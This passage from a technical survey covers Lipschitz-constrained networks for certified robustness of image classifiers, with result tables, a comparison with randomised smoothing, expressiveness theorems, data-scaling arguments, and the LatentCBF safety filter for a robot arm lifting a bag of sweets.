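Lai and colleagues designed a loss for Lipschitz networks, which cannot give every training image a large margin. A loss that always rewards larger margins, such as an earlier one that subtracts a multiple of the margin from cross-entropy, therefore wastes capacity on easy images. Their loss, logit annealing, multiplies the cross-entropy with offset and temperature by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\beta = 2$, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 for an image at $p = 0.9$ and by 0.25 for an image at $p = 0.5$.

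On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. The margin reward also spread the radii more widely, as one would expect if it favours images that are already easy. On ImageNet, logit annealing alone raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller, and at the larger radius of 108/255 the bigger network's certified accuracy fell from 43.0% to 42.5%.

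### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

In the original GloRo experiments on CIFAR-10, the network classified 77.0% of test images correctly and certified 58.4% at radius 36/255. It still classified 69.2% correctly under attacks of that size, so its true robust accuracy lies between 58.4% and 69.2%. (A later section covers flaws subsequently found in the released certifier.) An ordinary network of the same design classified 85.7% correctly without attacks and 31.9% under attack, but had no certified accuracy.

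The table shows how Lipschitz networks have improved since then. All figures are percentages at radius 36/255, from models trained without generated images.

| Model | Year | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 2021 | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – |
| CPL | 2022 | 78.5 | 64.4 | – | – |
| LiResNet | 2023 | 81.3 | 66.9 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
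| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

LiResNet, which Hu and colleagues trained with EMMA, gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Its residual layers helped because their norms are easy to bound tightly. LipNeXt is also trained with EMMA and appears to hold the current record for Lipschitz networks on both datasets.

Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from size. With 64 million parameters it certified 71.2% of CIFAR-10, only slightly more than BRONet with 68 million. It used 256 million parameters to reach the 73.2% in the table, and two billion for the ImageNet result.

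The ranking also depends on the radius. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 43.3% and the smaller one 45.9%. A 2022 network built from AOL layers reaches 49.0%, although its ordinary accuracy is 71.6%. A designer who expects larger input changes may therefore prefer a model that scores lower at the standard radius.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues also trained a separate LipNeXt for radius 1. This radius is seven times larger, but a change of that size spread evenly over the image is still less than one grey level per value. The model certified 22.4% of images and had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%, while LiResNet certified 14.2% and had an ordinary accuracy of 18.8%. Training for the larger radius lowered LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%, so no single LipNeXt model has both the 57.0% ordinary accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius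 1.

### Why more data helps

Certified training needs far more data than ordinary training, and diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images, can supply some of it. Hu and colleagues used diffusion models trained only on the original training set. Adding the generated images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.9% to 70.1% without using outside data.

Later models gained more from generated images. On CIFAR-10, four million of them raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3%. The certified accuracy of LipNeXt with 256 million parameters rose from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling the model's size raised it to 81.7%, with 92.7% ordinary accuracy. The larger model's certified accuracy was 68.6% at a radius of 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 37.6% to 40.7%, almost as high as that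 of the much larger LipNeXt trained without generated images.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use a constructed problem to explain the need for data. Each input has many features that are either +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. Another feature has a tiny value whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can label every input correctly from the tiny feature alone. A robust classifier can't use that feature, because an attacker can set it to zero with a tiny change, so the classifier has to learn the label for each combination of the ±1 features separately.

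With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and the classifier can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where a classifier can reach good ordinary accuracy using only some directions in which the images barely vary, but a robust classifier cannot rely on them.

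They also measured how certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the training set. Brau and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. Generated images seem to help much less. BRONet's four million extra images made the training set about 80 times larger, which is more than six doublings. At 5 points per doubling, accuracy would have risen by over 30 points, but it rose by 7.7. The gain per doubling must also shrink eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

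Researchers disagree about whether data or network capacity is the main obstacle. Lai and colleagues designed their loss for networks with limited capacity, while Prach and Lampert report that 1-Lipschitz networks can be robust on the training images but not on new ones. The LipNeXt results suggest that the answer depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging the network further improved ordinary accuracy but reduced certified accuracy, a sign of too little data. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2%. A safety critic that learns from a few hundred recorded failures is probably closer to the CIFAR-10 case.

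### Randomised smoothing

The main alternative to Lipschitz networks is randomised smoothing, which works with any existing classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the class that the classifier predicts most often. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for changes measured by Euclidean distance, and mentions a recent hybrid of the two.

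Smoothing also enforces a Lipschitz bound. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier picks a given class when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The score $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however steep the original classifier is.

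Suppose a classifier with one input picks class A for every positive number and class B for every negative one. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input $x$, the probability of A is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives $x/\sigma$, a straight line with slope $1/\sigma$. No other classifier produces a steeper transformed score.

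With several classes, the gap between two transformed scores can change at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$. If the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the certified radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is 0.64. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also hides more of the image and makes the votes less decisive.

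We can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate is uncertain. Researchers usually allow a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong, so a million certificates could include up to a thousand false ones. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all votes agree, 1,000 samples can certify a radius of at most about $2.5\sigma$ at this error rate, and 100,000 samples about $3.8\sigma$.

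When all votes agree, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that the number of samples grows exponentially as the error rate falls. The method takes a lot of computation mainly because even the usual error rate requires many samples.

In the GloRo experiments, GloRo certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took over ten hours, or almost four seconds per image. LiResNet certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute, while studies of smoothing usually test only about 500 of them. At this setting, smoothing is too slow for a filter that checks a camera image many times a second, but an auditor could use it to examine a few hundred inputs offline.

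Smoothing's advantage is accuracy on large images. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification, and certified 71% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. Those certificates also hold at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt reaches 41.2%. Smoothing can use the best available classifier without retraining it under a constraint, which helps explain the gap.

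Results on smaller images were more mixed. In the 2021 comparison at a radius of 36/255, smoothing certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 against GloRo's 58.4%, but 16.9% of Tiny-ImageNet against GloRo's 22.4%. Both methods have improved since, so these figures mostly show that smoothing does not always certify more images.

### Segmentation and object detection

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline an organ in a medical scan. Brau and colleagues cite recent work that certifies such networks with Lipschitz bounds. Each pixel has its own margin, so the radius formula applies directly and gives each pixel its own certified radius.

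The bound also limits how many pixels an attacker can cause to be misclassified at once. If the whole output is 1-Lipschitz, an input change of length $\varepsilon$ moves it by at most $\varepsilon$. Changing the class of a pixel with margin $M$ requires moving that pixel's scores by at least $M/\sqrt2$. The squares of these movements add across pixels, so changing the class of $k$ such pixels requires $\varepsilon^2 \ge kM^2/2$. If every pixel has a margin of 0.2, an attacker needs an input change of at least 0.14 to change the class of one pixel, and a change ten times as large can affect at most 100. For a safety component that checks whether an obstacle covers thousands of pixels, this limit may be more useful than a separate radius for each pixel.

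Object detectors are harder to certify because they return a varying number of boxes, each with a position, a size and a class. A small change might move a box, split it or remove it, so there is no single margin to divide by $L$. *LipSSD* (2026) applies Lipschitz constraints to SSD, a detector that finds all objects in one pass. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, but the finished network runs at the same speed. Its ordinary accuracy was competitive on KITTI (driving scenes) and LARD (runway images), but lower than SSD's on the more varied photographs of Pascal VOC.

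LipSSD improves robustness against attacks and leaves certified detection to future work. Its robustness results are therefore empirical, so a stronger attack could lower them.

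## What the constraint costs in expressiveness

A 1-Lipschitz image classifier is usually less accurate than an ordinary one. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with and without the constraint. The ordinary network classified 93.0% of the test images correctly, and the 1-Lipschitz network 63.1%.

A gap like this can have three causes. The constrained architecture may be unable to represent a good classifier. Training may fail to find a good classifier that the architecture can represent. Or the training loss may favour larger margins at the expense of accuracy, a tradeoff the designer can adjust with a single setting.

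### What ReLU networks cannot represent

The absolute value function is 1-Lipschitz, but in the two-neuron ReLU network that computes it, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 2. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that no ReLU network computing the function has a smaller product when distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate.

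The proof uses a measure of how much a function bends. For a function of one variable, this total is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in its slope, plus the size of the slope at each far end. A straight line with slope $w$ has a total of $2|w|$. Applying a ReLU never increases the total, and a weighted sum increases it at most in proportion to the weights, so a network with layer product $k$ has a total of at most $2k$. The slope of $|x|$ changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, which gives a total of 4, so a network that represents $|x|$ must have $k$ of at least 2.

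The layer product overestimates the true constant by more when a function bends more often. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has a total of 20, so its layer product is at least 10, although its true constant is 1. A certifier that relies on the layer product would report radii at most a tenth of those the true constant would justify.

Huster and colleagues say that this limit carries over to Euclidean distance, but they assume that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum-change norm, which is false for the column $(1, 1)^\top$. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved a valid Euclidean result in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. A network is linear if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, every activation is 1-Lipschitz, non-decreasing and applied to one neuron at a time, and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. No layer can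 lengthen the gradient, so none can shorten it if its length is to be 1. A ReLU layer avoids shortening it only where all the neurons that affect the output are on, and there the layer passes their inputs through unchanged.

### Architectures that remove the limit

GroupSort, the activation that sorts neurons within small groups, avoids this problem. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as we like on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof needs only two abilities:

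1. For any two inputs and any two target values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, some network must hit both targets. A single linear layer does this.
2. For any two networks in the family, the larger and the smaller of their outputs must also belong to the family. Run the networks side by side and sort their two outputs, and this gives both.

A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating functions, does the rest.

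The theorem applies to networks that limit the absolute row sums of the weight matrices after the first layer, whereas most constructions described earlier limit spectral norms. The proof fails for spectral norms because stacking two matrices of norm 1 can give a matrix of norm $\sqrt2$. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although in practice they found no Lipschitz function that networks with limited spectral norms failed to approximate.

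Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU networks can also recover full expressiveness if they have residual layers like those of CPL. A single layer shows how. With $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and no bias, the residual layer computes

$$x - 2W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) = \big(\max(x_1, x_2),\ \min(x_1, x_2)\big).$$

A stack of layers with the MaxMin activation can build any 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces, because every such function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions with slopes of at most 1.

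Brau and colleagues take this as evidence that residual connections are enough for expressiveness, but the theorem they cite leaves the input layer unconstrained and requires only that the whole function be 1-Lipschitz. Existing CPL-type networks usually constrain the input layer too, and Murari and colleagues say their theorem does not cover those that do. Their second theorem covers a design that explicitly constrains every part. Each layer needs only three more neurons than the network has inputs, but the design adds constrained linear maps between the residual layers, and its depth grows with the number of flat pieces.

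These guarantees suit a critic with a single score. For a classifier with many scores, Anil and colleagues have a result for maximum-change distance, but the Euclidean case is open. Murari and colleagues can approximate several outputs at once, but only with networks that may exceed the Lipschitz bound. The gap may matter little in practice, because a designer could use a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class. The difference between two scores would then change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the certified radius would be $M/2$ instead of $M/\sqrt2$, about 29% smaller.

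The theorems also don't establish how well a network of practical size will perform. Anil and colleagues tested this on a cone, a function whose slope is 1 in every direction away from its tip. They trained networks to estimate a Wasserstein distance for which the cone is the ideal critic, so a perfect network would score 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
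|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MaxMin can reproduce a full sort by repeatedly swapping pairs, so the activations in the last two rows have the same expressive power given enough layers. With seven layers, their performance differs. Full sorting is not always the better choice, though, because Anil and colleagues found that it is often harder to train.

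### Keeping the boundary and shrinking the score

A Lipschitz constraint does not limit how accurate a classifier can be. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that if a network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $g/L$ is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same decision on every input, so its accuracy and each input's true distance to the decision boundary are unchanged.

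The argument also works for plain ReLU networks with constrained layers. Spectral normalisation with suitably rescaled biases only shrinks the output, as when $|x|$ became $|x|/2$, so no decision changes. A poor architecture therefore only reduces the margin. A ReLU network can represent the same decision boundary as a GroupSort network, but its scores may be so small that the certificates are useless.

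Béthune and colleagues tested the claim by training a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. It fitted 99.96% of them. They also fitted a 1-Lipschitz network to the outline of a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners at every scale. Training can evidently find very complicated boundaries under the constraint, but the experiments do not show that it can find them with useful margins.

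For regression, where the value of the output matters as well as its sign, the constraint does limit expressiveness, as Béthune and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a critic should output the probability of a crash, and the true probability rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1. A 1-Lipschitz critic can rise by only 0.1 over that distance, so it must be wrong by at least 0.45 at one end. If the safety filter only checks which side of a threshold the score falls on, the designer can scale down the target values to avoid the problem. If the filter adds the probability to other penalties, the designer needs to allow a larger $L$.

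### How the temperature sets the trade

A designer who trains a 1-Lipschitz network with ordinary cross-entropy has already chosen a trade between accuracy and margin, perhaps without noticing. Most software sets the temperature $t$ to 1, and a 1-Lipschitz network cannot make up for a poor setting by enlarging its scores. (Béthune and colleagues use the inverse, $1/t$, and call that the temperature.)

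In a simple example, class A occupies positions 0 and 2 on a line, and class B occupies 1 and 3. In each class, 60% of the examples are at the outer position (0 or 3) and 40% at the inner one. The table gives the 1-Lipschitz score that minimises the cross-entropy at each of three temperatures. With a single score, an example's margin is also its certified radius, and a negative margin means the example is misclassified.

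| Temperature $t$ | Margin, outer examples | Margin, inner examples | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.22 | −0.22 | 0.64 | 60% |

Every classifier in the table satisfies the same bound, and in every case a perfect classifier also satisfies it. At $t = 2$, however, the classifier that minimises the loss misclassifies the inner examples, because its score can then keep falling from one end of the line to the other, which gives the majority larger margins.

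Béthune and colleagues proved that as the temperature $t$ grows, the loss approaches a constant minus a multiple of the average margin, and the score that minimises it becomes the critic of a Wasserstein GAN. That critic can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50% even if the two classes never overlap. They also proved that as $t$ goes to zero, the loss approaches one that rewards only accuracy. They conclude that the default temperature is partly responsible for the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. With a well-chosen temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections or batch normalisation.

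This matters for safety data, where the inner examples might be a rare type of failure. The average certified radius can be high even when the classifier gets these examples wrong, so a designer should check the margins for each known failure type separately.

### Scaling the constant instead

Dividing scores by the temperature $t$ has the same effect on the loss as allowing a Lipschitz constant $L$ of $1/t$. Chiron and colleagues therefore drop the temperature and train the same constrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of $L$. The last column gives accuracy under a strong attack with a radius of 0.5, about three and a half times the certified radius of 36/255.

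| $L$ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Raising $L$ from 1 to 4 improves all three figures, so a designer who keeps $L = 1$ with the default loss loses accuracy for no benefit. Beyond 4, ordinary accuracy rises while certified accuracy falls. The certificates shrink much faster than the robustness measured by attacks. At $L = 128$ almost no image has a certificate, yet about a third are still classified correctly under attack at the larger radius.

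LiST chooses $L$ automatically by aiming for calibration, meaning that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature $T$ that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, and replaces $L$ with $L/T$. If the network is overconfident, $T$ is above 1 and the constraint tightens. On CIFAR-10, LiST settled near $L = 35$ from starting values of $L$ between 0.01 and 10, with less than 3% spread between runs.

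At that point the network had 86.6% ordinary accuracy, and its confidence values were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Its certified accuracy was 34.5%, though a separate comparison in the same paper gives about 26% for what appears to be the same setting. Both figures are far below the 62.1% at $L = 4$, so calibration is a poor guide to certified accuracy. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 76.9%, with a confidence error of 1.2 points. That version would suit a filter that hands over to a fallback controller when confidence falls below a set threshold. The fixed network with $L = 4$ has similar accuracy, but its confidence is off by 13.5 points.

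### Whether real classes are far enough apart

If pictures of cats and dogs lay closer together than the certified radius, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in several image datasets. On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value. Attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.031, so even the closest two images from different classes are almost seven times as far apart as an attack can move one of them.

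Huster and colleagues found that for 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in Euclidean distance. A Lipschitz score with its boundary halfway between the classes, like the one in Leino and colleagues' proof, would certify those images at a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the standard 36/255.

So overlap between the classes does not explain the accuracy that networks lose on the images in these datasets. The argument is weaker for new images, because two classes can be well separated in a sample while the boundary between them is too complicated to learn from it. Huster and colleagues construct such a score by storing every example, and they expect it to generalise poorly.

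### The Bubeck–Sellke law

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason why fitting data smoothly may take a very large network. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $p$ the number of parameters. If the network fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

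The symbol $\gtrsim$ omits logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on the noise and on how closely the network fits it. The inputs are scaled to length about 1. A Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore needs roughly $p = nd$ parameters, although $n$ can be enough to fit the labels if the network need not be smooth.

A rough count explains the formula. Under many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that a particular function with constant $L$ matches the noise in $n$ labels is only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent, very roughly, $e^p$ distinct functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula.

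The law rests on three assumptions. The labels must contain real noise. The inputs must come from a distribution in which smooth functions are nearly constant, such as a high-dimensional Gaussian or a mixture of a few such distributions. The parameters must have moderate size, and changing them must have a bounded effect on the output, which rules out tricks such as encoding a whole dataset in the digits of one number.

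CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The formula implies that a network with 1.5 million parameters would need a constant of about 10, and one with 154 million would need a constant of about 1. ImageNet has 1.28 million images with 150,528 values each, so $nd$ is about 193 billion, roughly a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt model.

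This fits the LipNeXt results, in which extra parameters kept raising certified accuracy on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 without generated images. Ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern, so the results are weak evidence for the law. The numbers are also uncertain by a large factor, because neighbouring pixels are similar and the effective dimension of images is much smaller than the pixel count. The law applies only to networks that fit the noise, so a designer whose human raters disagree about which outputs are dangerous can avoid it by stopping training before the critic reproduces every individual rating.

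### A low-dimensional case

The constraint can have little effect on expressiveness when a network has few inputs. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021) describes a Lipschitz network built for LHCb, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. The detector produces far more data than anyone can store, so software called a trigger decides in real time which collisions to keep. The network looks for decays of particles containing heavy quarks, using a handful of measured quantities such as momentum and the distance by which a track misses the collision point.

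The physicists wanted the score to change gradually, in case the detector's calibration drifted. They also wanted it never to fall when certain quantities rose, so that the trigger would keep unusually long-lived particles even if the training data contained none. A Lipschitz bound makes the second property easy to guarantee. Let $g$ be a network whose slope along each input lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and let $S$ be the set of inputs that must never lower the score. Then use

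$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} x_i.$$

The added term contributes a slope of $\lambda$ along each input in $S$, so the total slope along each of these inputs lies between 0 and $2\lambda$. The network uses GroupSort activations. Classification performance fell slightly, and LHCb adopted the network as its main selection algorithm for the data-taking period that began in 2022.

A result by Béthune and colleagues suggests why the number of inputs matters so much. They considered 1-Lipschitz classifiers that abstain when the score is within $m$ of the threshold, and bounded the largest number of points that such classifiers can label in every possible way. A learner may need more data when this number is larger. For two inputs between 0 and 1 and a margin $m$ of 0.1, it is between about 32 and 286. Both bounds grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so for 3,072 pixel values they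 are too large to guarantee anything.

The two cases differ in smoothness as well as dimension. Heavy-quark decays become gradually more likely as the measured quantities rise, so the correct output already varied smoothly. The correct output of a robot's critic may change abruptly at the edge of a table, even if the critic has just as few inputs.

### How much each cause explains

On CIFAR-10, most of the lost accuracy comes from the scale of the loss function. In the experiments by Chiron and colleagues, raising $L$ from 1 to 128 recovered 25.4 of the 29.8 points between the 1-Lipschitz network and the ordinary one. The experiment does not separate the possible causes of the remaining 4.4 points. The constrained networks had different layers and no batch normalisation, and trained for about 2,200 epochs instead of 100.

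At $L = 128$ no certificates remain, so the harder question is how much accuracy a network must lose to keep them. Trained with generated images, the largest LipNeXt model came within half a point of the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had a certified accuracy of 81.7%. It is much larger and used much more data, so the comparison is not like for like, but the result shows that the bound itself does not force a large loss of accuracy at this radius. Class overlap is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between the model's ordinary and certified accuracy. Nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to limited data, imperfect training or any limits specific to networks with several outputs, which remain an open question.

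The gap is much wider on ImageNet, where LipNeXt reaches 57.0% accuracy and good ordinary classifiers exceed 80%. LipNeXt improves with more parameters, which suggests that model size is part of the reason, but there is no breakdown like the one for CIFAR-10.

For a new component, a designer can find the main cause with a few training runs. If raising $L$ quickly improves accuracy on the training data, the margin set in the loss was too large. If training accuracy stays low even at a large $L$, the problem is the architecture or the optimiser, and replacing ReLU with MaxMin is an easy change to try. If certified accuracy is high on the training data but low on new data, the component needs more training examples.

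## Smoothing the critic in a robot's safety filter

At every step, a robot's safety filter has to compare many possible movements, so it needs a score that separates the safer ones from the riskier ones. LatentCBF, the method that Nakamura and colleagues developed for the bag-carrying robot, smooths the critic for this purpose. It doesn't produce a certified radius. ("CBF" stands for control barrier function, a barrier function for a system that a controller can steer.)

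### From camera images to a safety value

The robot arm has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. A pretrained encoder turns images from two cameras into embeddings. These embeddings and the arm's position together form the latent state. A world model, trained on 735 recorded runs, predicts how a given movement will change the latent state.

People label the recorded images as failed if sweets have spilled and as safe otherwise. A small network learns the failure score $\ell$ from these labels. The score should be positive for safe states and negative for failed ones. Roboticists call $\ell$ a margin function, which differs from a classifier's margin.

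The failure score describes only the present. A bag may be tilted so far that nothing can save it, although no sweets have fallen out yet. The safety value $V$ looks ahead:

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}.$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. $V(s)$ is the lowest failure score the robot will receive from $s$ onwards if it acts as safely as possible, so a negative value means failure is unavoidable.

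Solving this equation exactly is not feasible for a latent state with hundreds of dimensions, so reinforcement learning inside the world model trains two networks instead. A critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates $V(f(s,a))$, and a safety policy learns to choose the action with the highest $Q$.

### Switching filters and minimal-change filters

A switching filter hands control to the safety policy when the critic's score for the task controller's proposed action falls below a small threshold $\varepsilon$. This can prevent spills, but the safety policy's objective does not include lifting the bag.

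A minimal-change filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$Q(s,a) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(V(s) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $V(s) = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. An action then needs a score of at least 0.455, so the robot can give up only a tenth of its safety reserve in one step. If the proposed action scores 0.3, a switching filter accepts it, while a minimal-change filter adjusts it. The minimal-change filter therefore steps in earlier, but it can often make do with a small correction.

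LatentCBF searches for that correction by sampling. It scores 7,600 candidate movements, nearly half of them blends of the task controller's action and the safety policy's, in about 10 milliseconds. It is this fast because the critic scores an action directly. When the world model had to run before scoring, 30 candidates took 115 milliseconds, and 50 exhausted the graphics processor's memory. If no candidate satisfies the condition, the safety policy takes over.

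### Why a classifier-style score cannot rank actions

A cart one metre from a ledge can move up to 0.3 metres per step and can stop at once. The failure score is the cart's distance to the ledge in metres. Moving 0.1 metres leads to a value of 0.9, and moving 0.3 metres leads to 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.85$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the filter allows a first step of at most 0.15 metres and shorter ones after that, so the cart slows down gradually.

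If the distance is replaced with a classifier-style score of 1 on the safe side and −1 beyond the ledge, every step that stays on the safe side leads to a value of 1, so the filter cannot distinguish between these steps. It lets the cart take three full steps and intervenes only when the next one would carry the cart over the ledge.

Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern for a simulated car that drives at constant speed past two round obstacles and whose only control is how sharply it turns. They computed the safety value numerically from the exact equations of motion, so no learning error was involved. All the sampled turns had similarly high values with a classifier-style failure score, but about half rated as less safe than the rest with a smooth one.

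### How steep the safety value can become

For training, the equation for $V$ includes a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which gives distant failures less weight:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}.$$

Let $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ be the Lipschitz constants of the failure score and the value, and let $L_f$ be the largest factor by which one step can push two states apart when the robot takes the same action in both. Nakamura and colleagues proved that if $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

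$$L_V \le C\,L_\ell, \qquad \text{where } C = \max\Big(\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f},\ 1\Big).$$

The theorem's bound follows from comparing $V$ at two states a distance $d$ apart. The first term of $V$ differs between them by at most $(1-\gamma)L_\ell d$. The minimum differs by at most the larger of $L_\ell d$ and $L_V L_f d$. If $L_\ell d$ is larger, the total difference is at most $L_\ell d$. Otherwise, $L_V \le (1-\gamma)L_\ell + \gamma L_f L_V$, and solving for $L_V$ gives the fraction in the theorem.

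With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.05$, the fraction is $0.1/0.055$, so the value can be at most about 1.8 times as steep as the failure score. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma L_f$ is 1.04 and the theorem gives no bound, because each step can enlarge a difference by 5% while the discount shrinks its weight by only 1%.

These numbers are realistic for the simulated car. A small difference in heading becomes a difference in position. Over one 0.1-second step, this gives an $L_f$ of about 1.05 if a unit of position and a radian count equally. The theorem then requires $\gamma$ below about 0.95, a horizon of roughly 20 steps, or two seconds. But Nakamura and colleagues trained their critics with $\gamma = 0.995$, for which $L_f$ would have to be below 1.005. They acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a learned latent space, and that contact between objects can make $L_f$ large.

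The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee anything about the trained robot. It also gives only an upper bound, which shows that a smooth failure score can be enough to make the value smooth. The argument that a smooth score is needed relies on examples like the ledge.

### The training loss

LatentCBF trains the failure score with a version of the Wasserstein critic's loss, using failed states in place of generated images and safe states in place of real ones:

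$$\lambda_w\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[\ell(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\ell(z)]\big) + \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla \ell(\hat z)\| - \beta)^2\big] + \lambda_{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\max(0, -\ell(z))] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[\max(0, \ell(z))]\big).$$

The first two parts work as they do for the Wasserstein critic, with $\hat z$ on lines between safe and failed states and a target slope of $\beta$ instead of 1. They would not change if we added a constant to every score, so the third part is needed to put zero at the boundary between safe and failed. (The paper prints this part with "min" instead of "max", which would make training ignore misclassified states.)

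Training uses the same yes-or-no labels as a classifier. Nobody has to judge how close a bag is to spilling, because the penalty spreads the change in score over the space between the two groups.

An earlier section recommended a one-sided penalty for most safety scores, because a score may rightly be flat far from danger. A minimal-change filter is an exception, since it cannot rank actions where the score is flat. The two-sided penalty discourages flat regions as well as steep ones.

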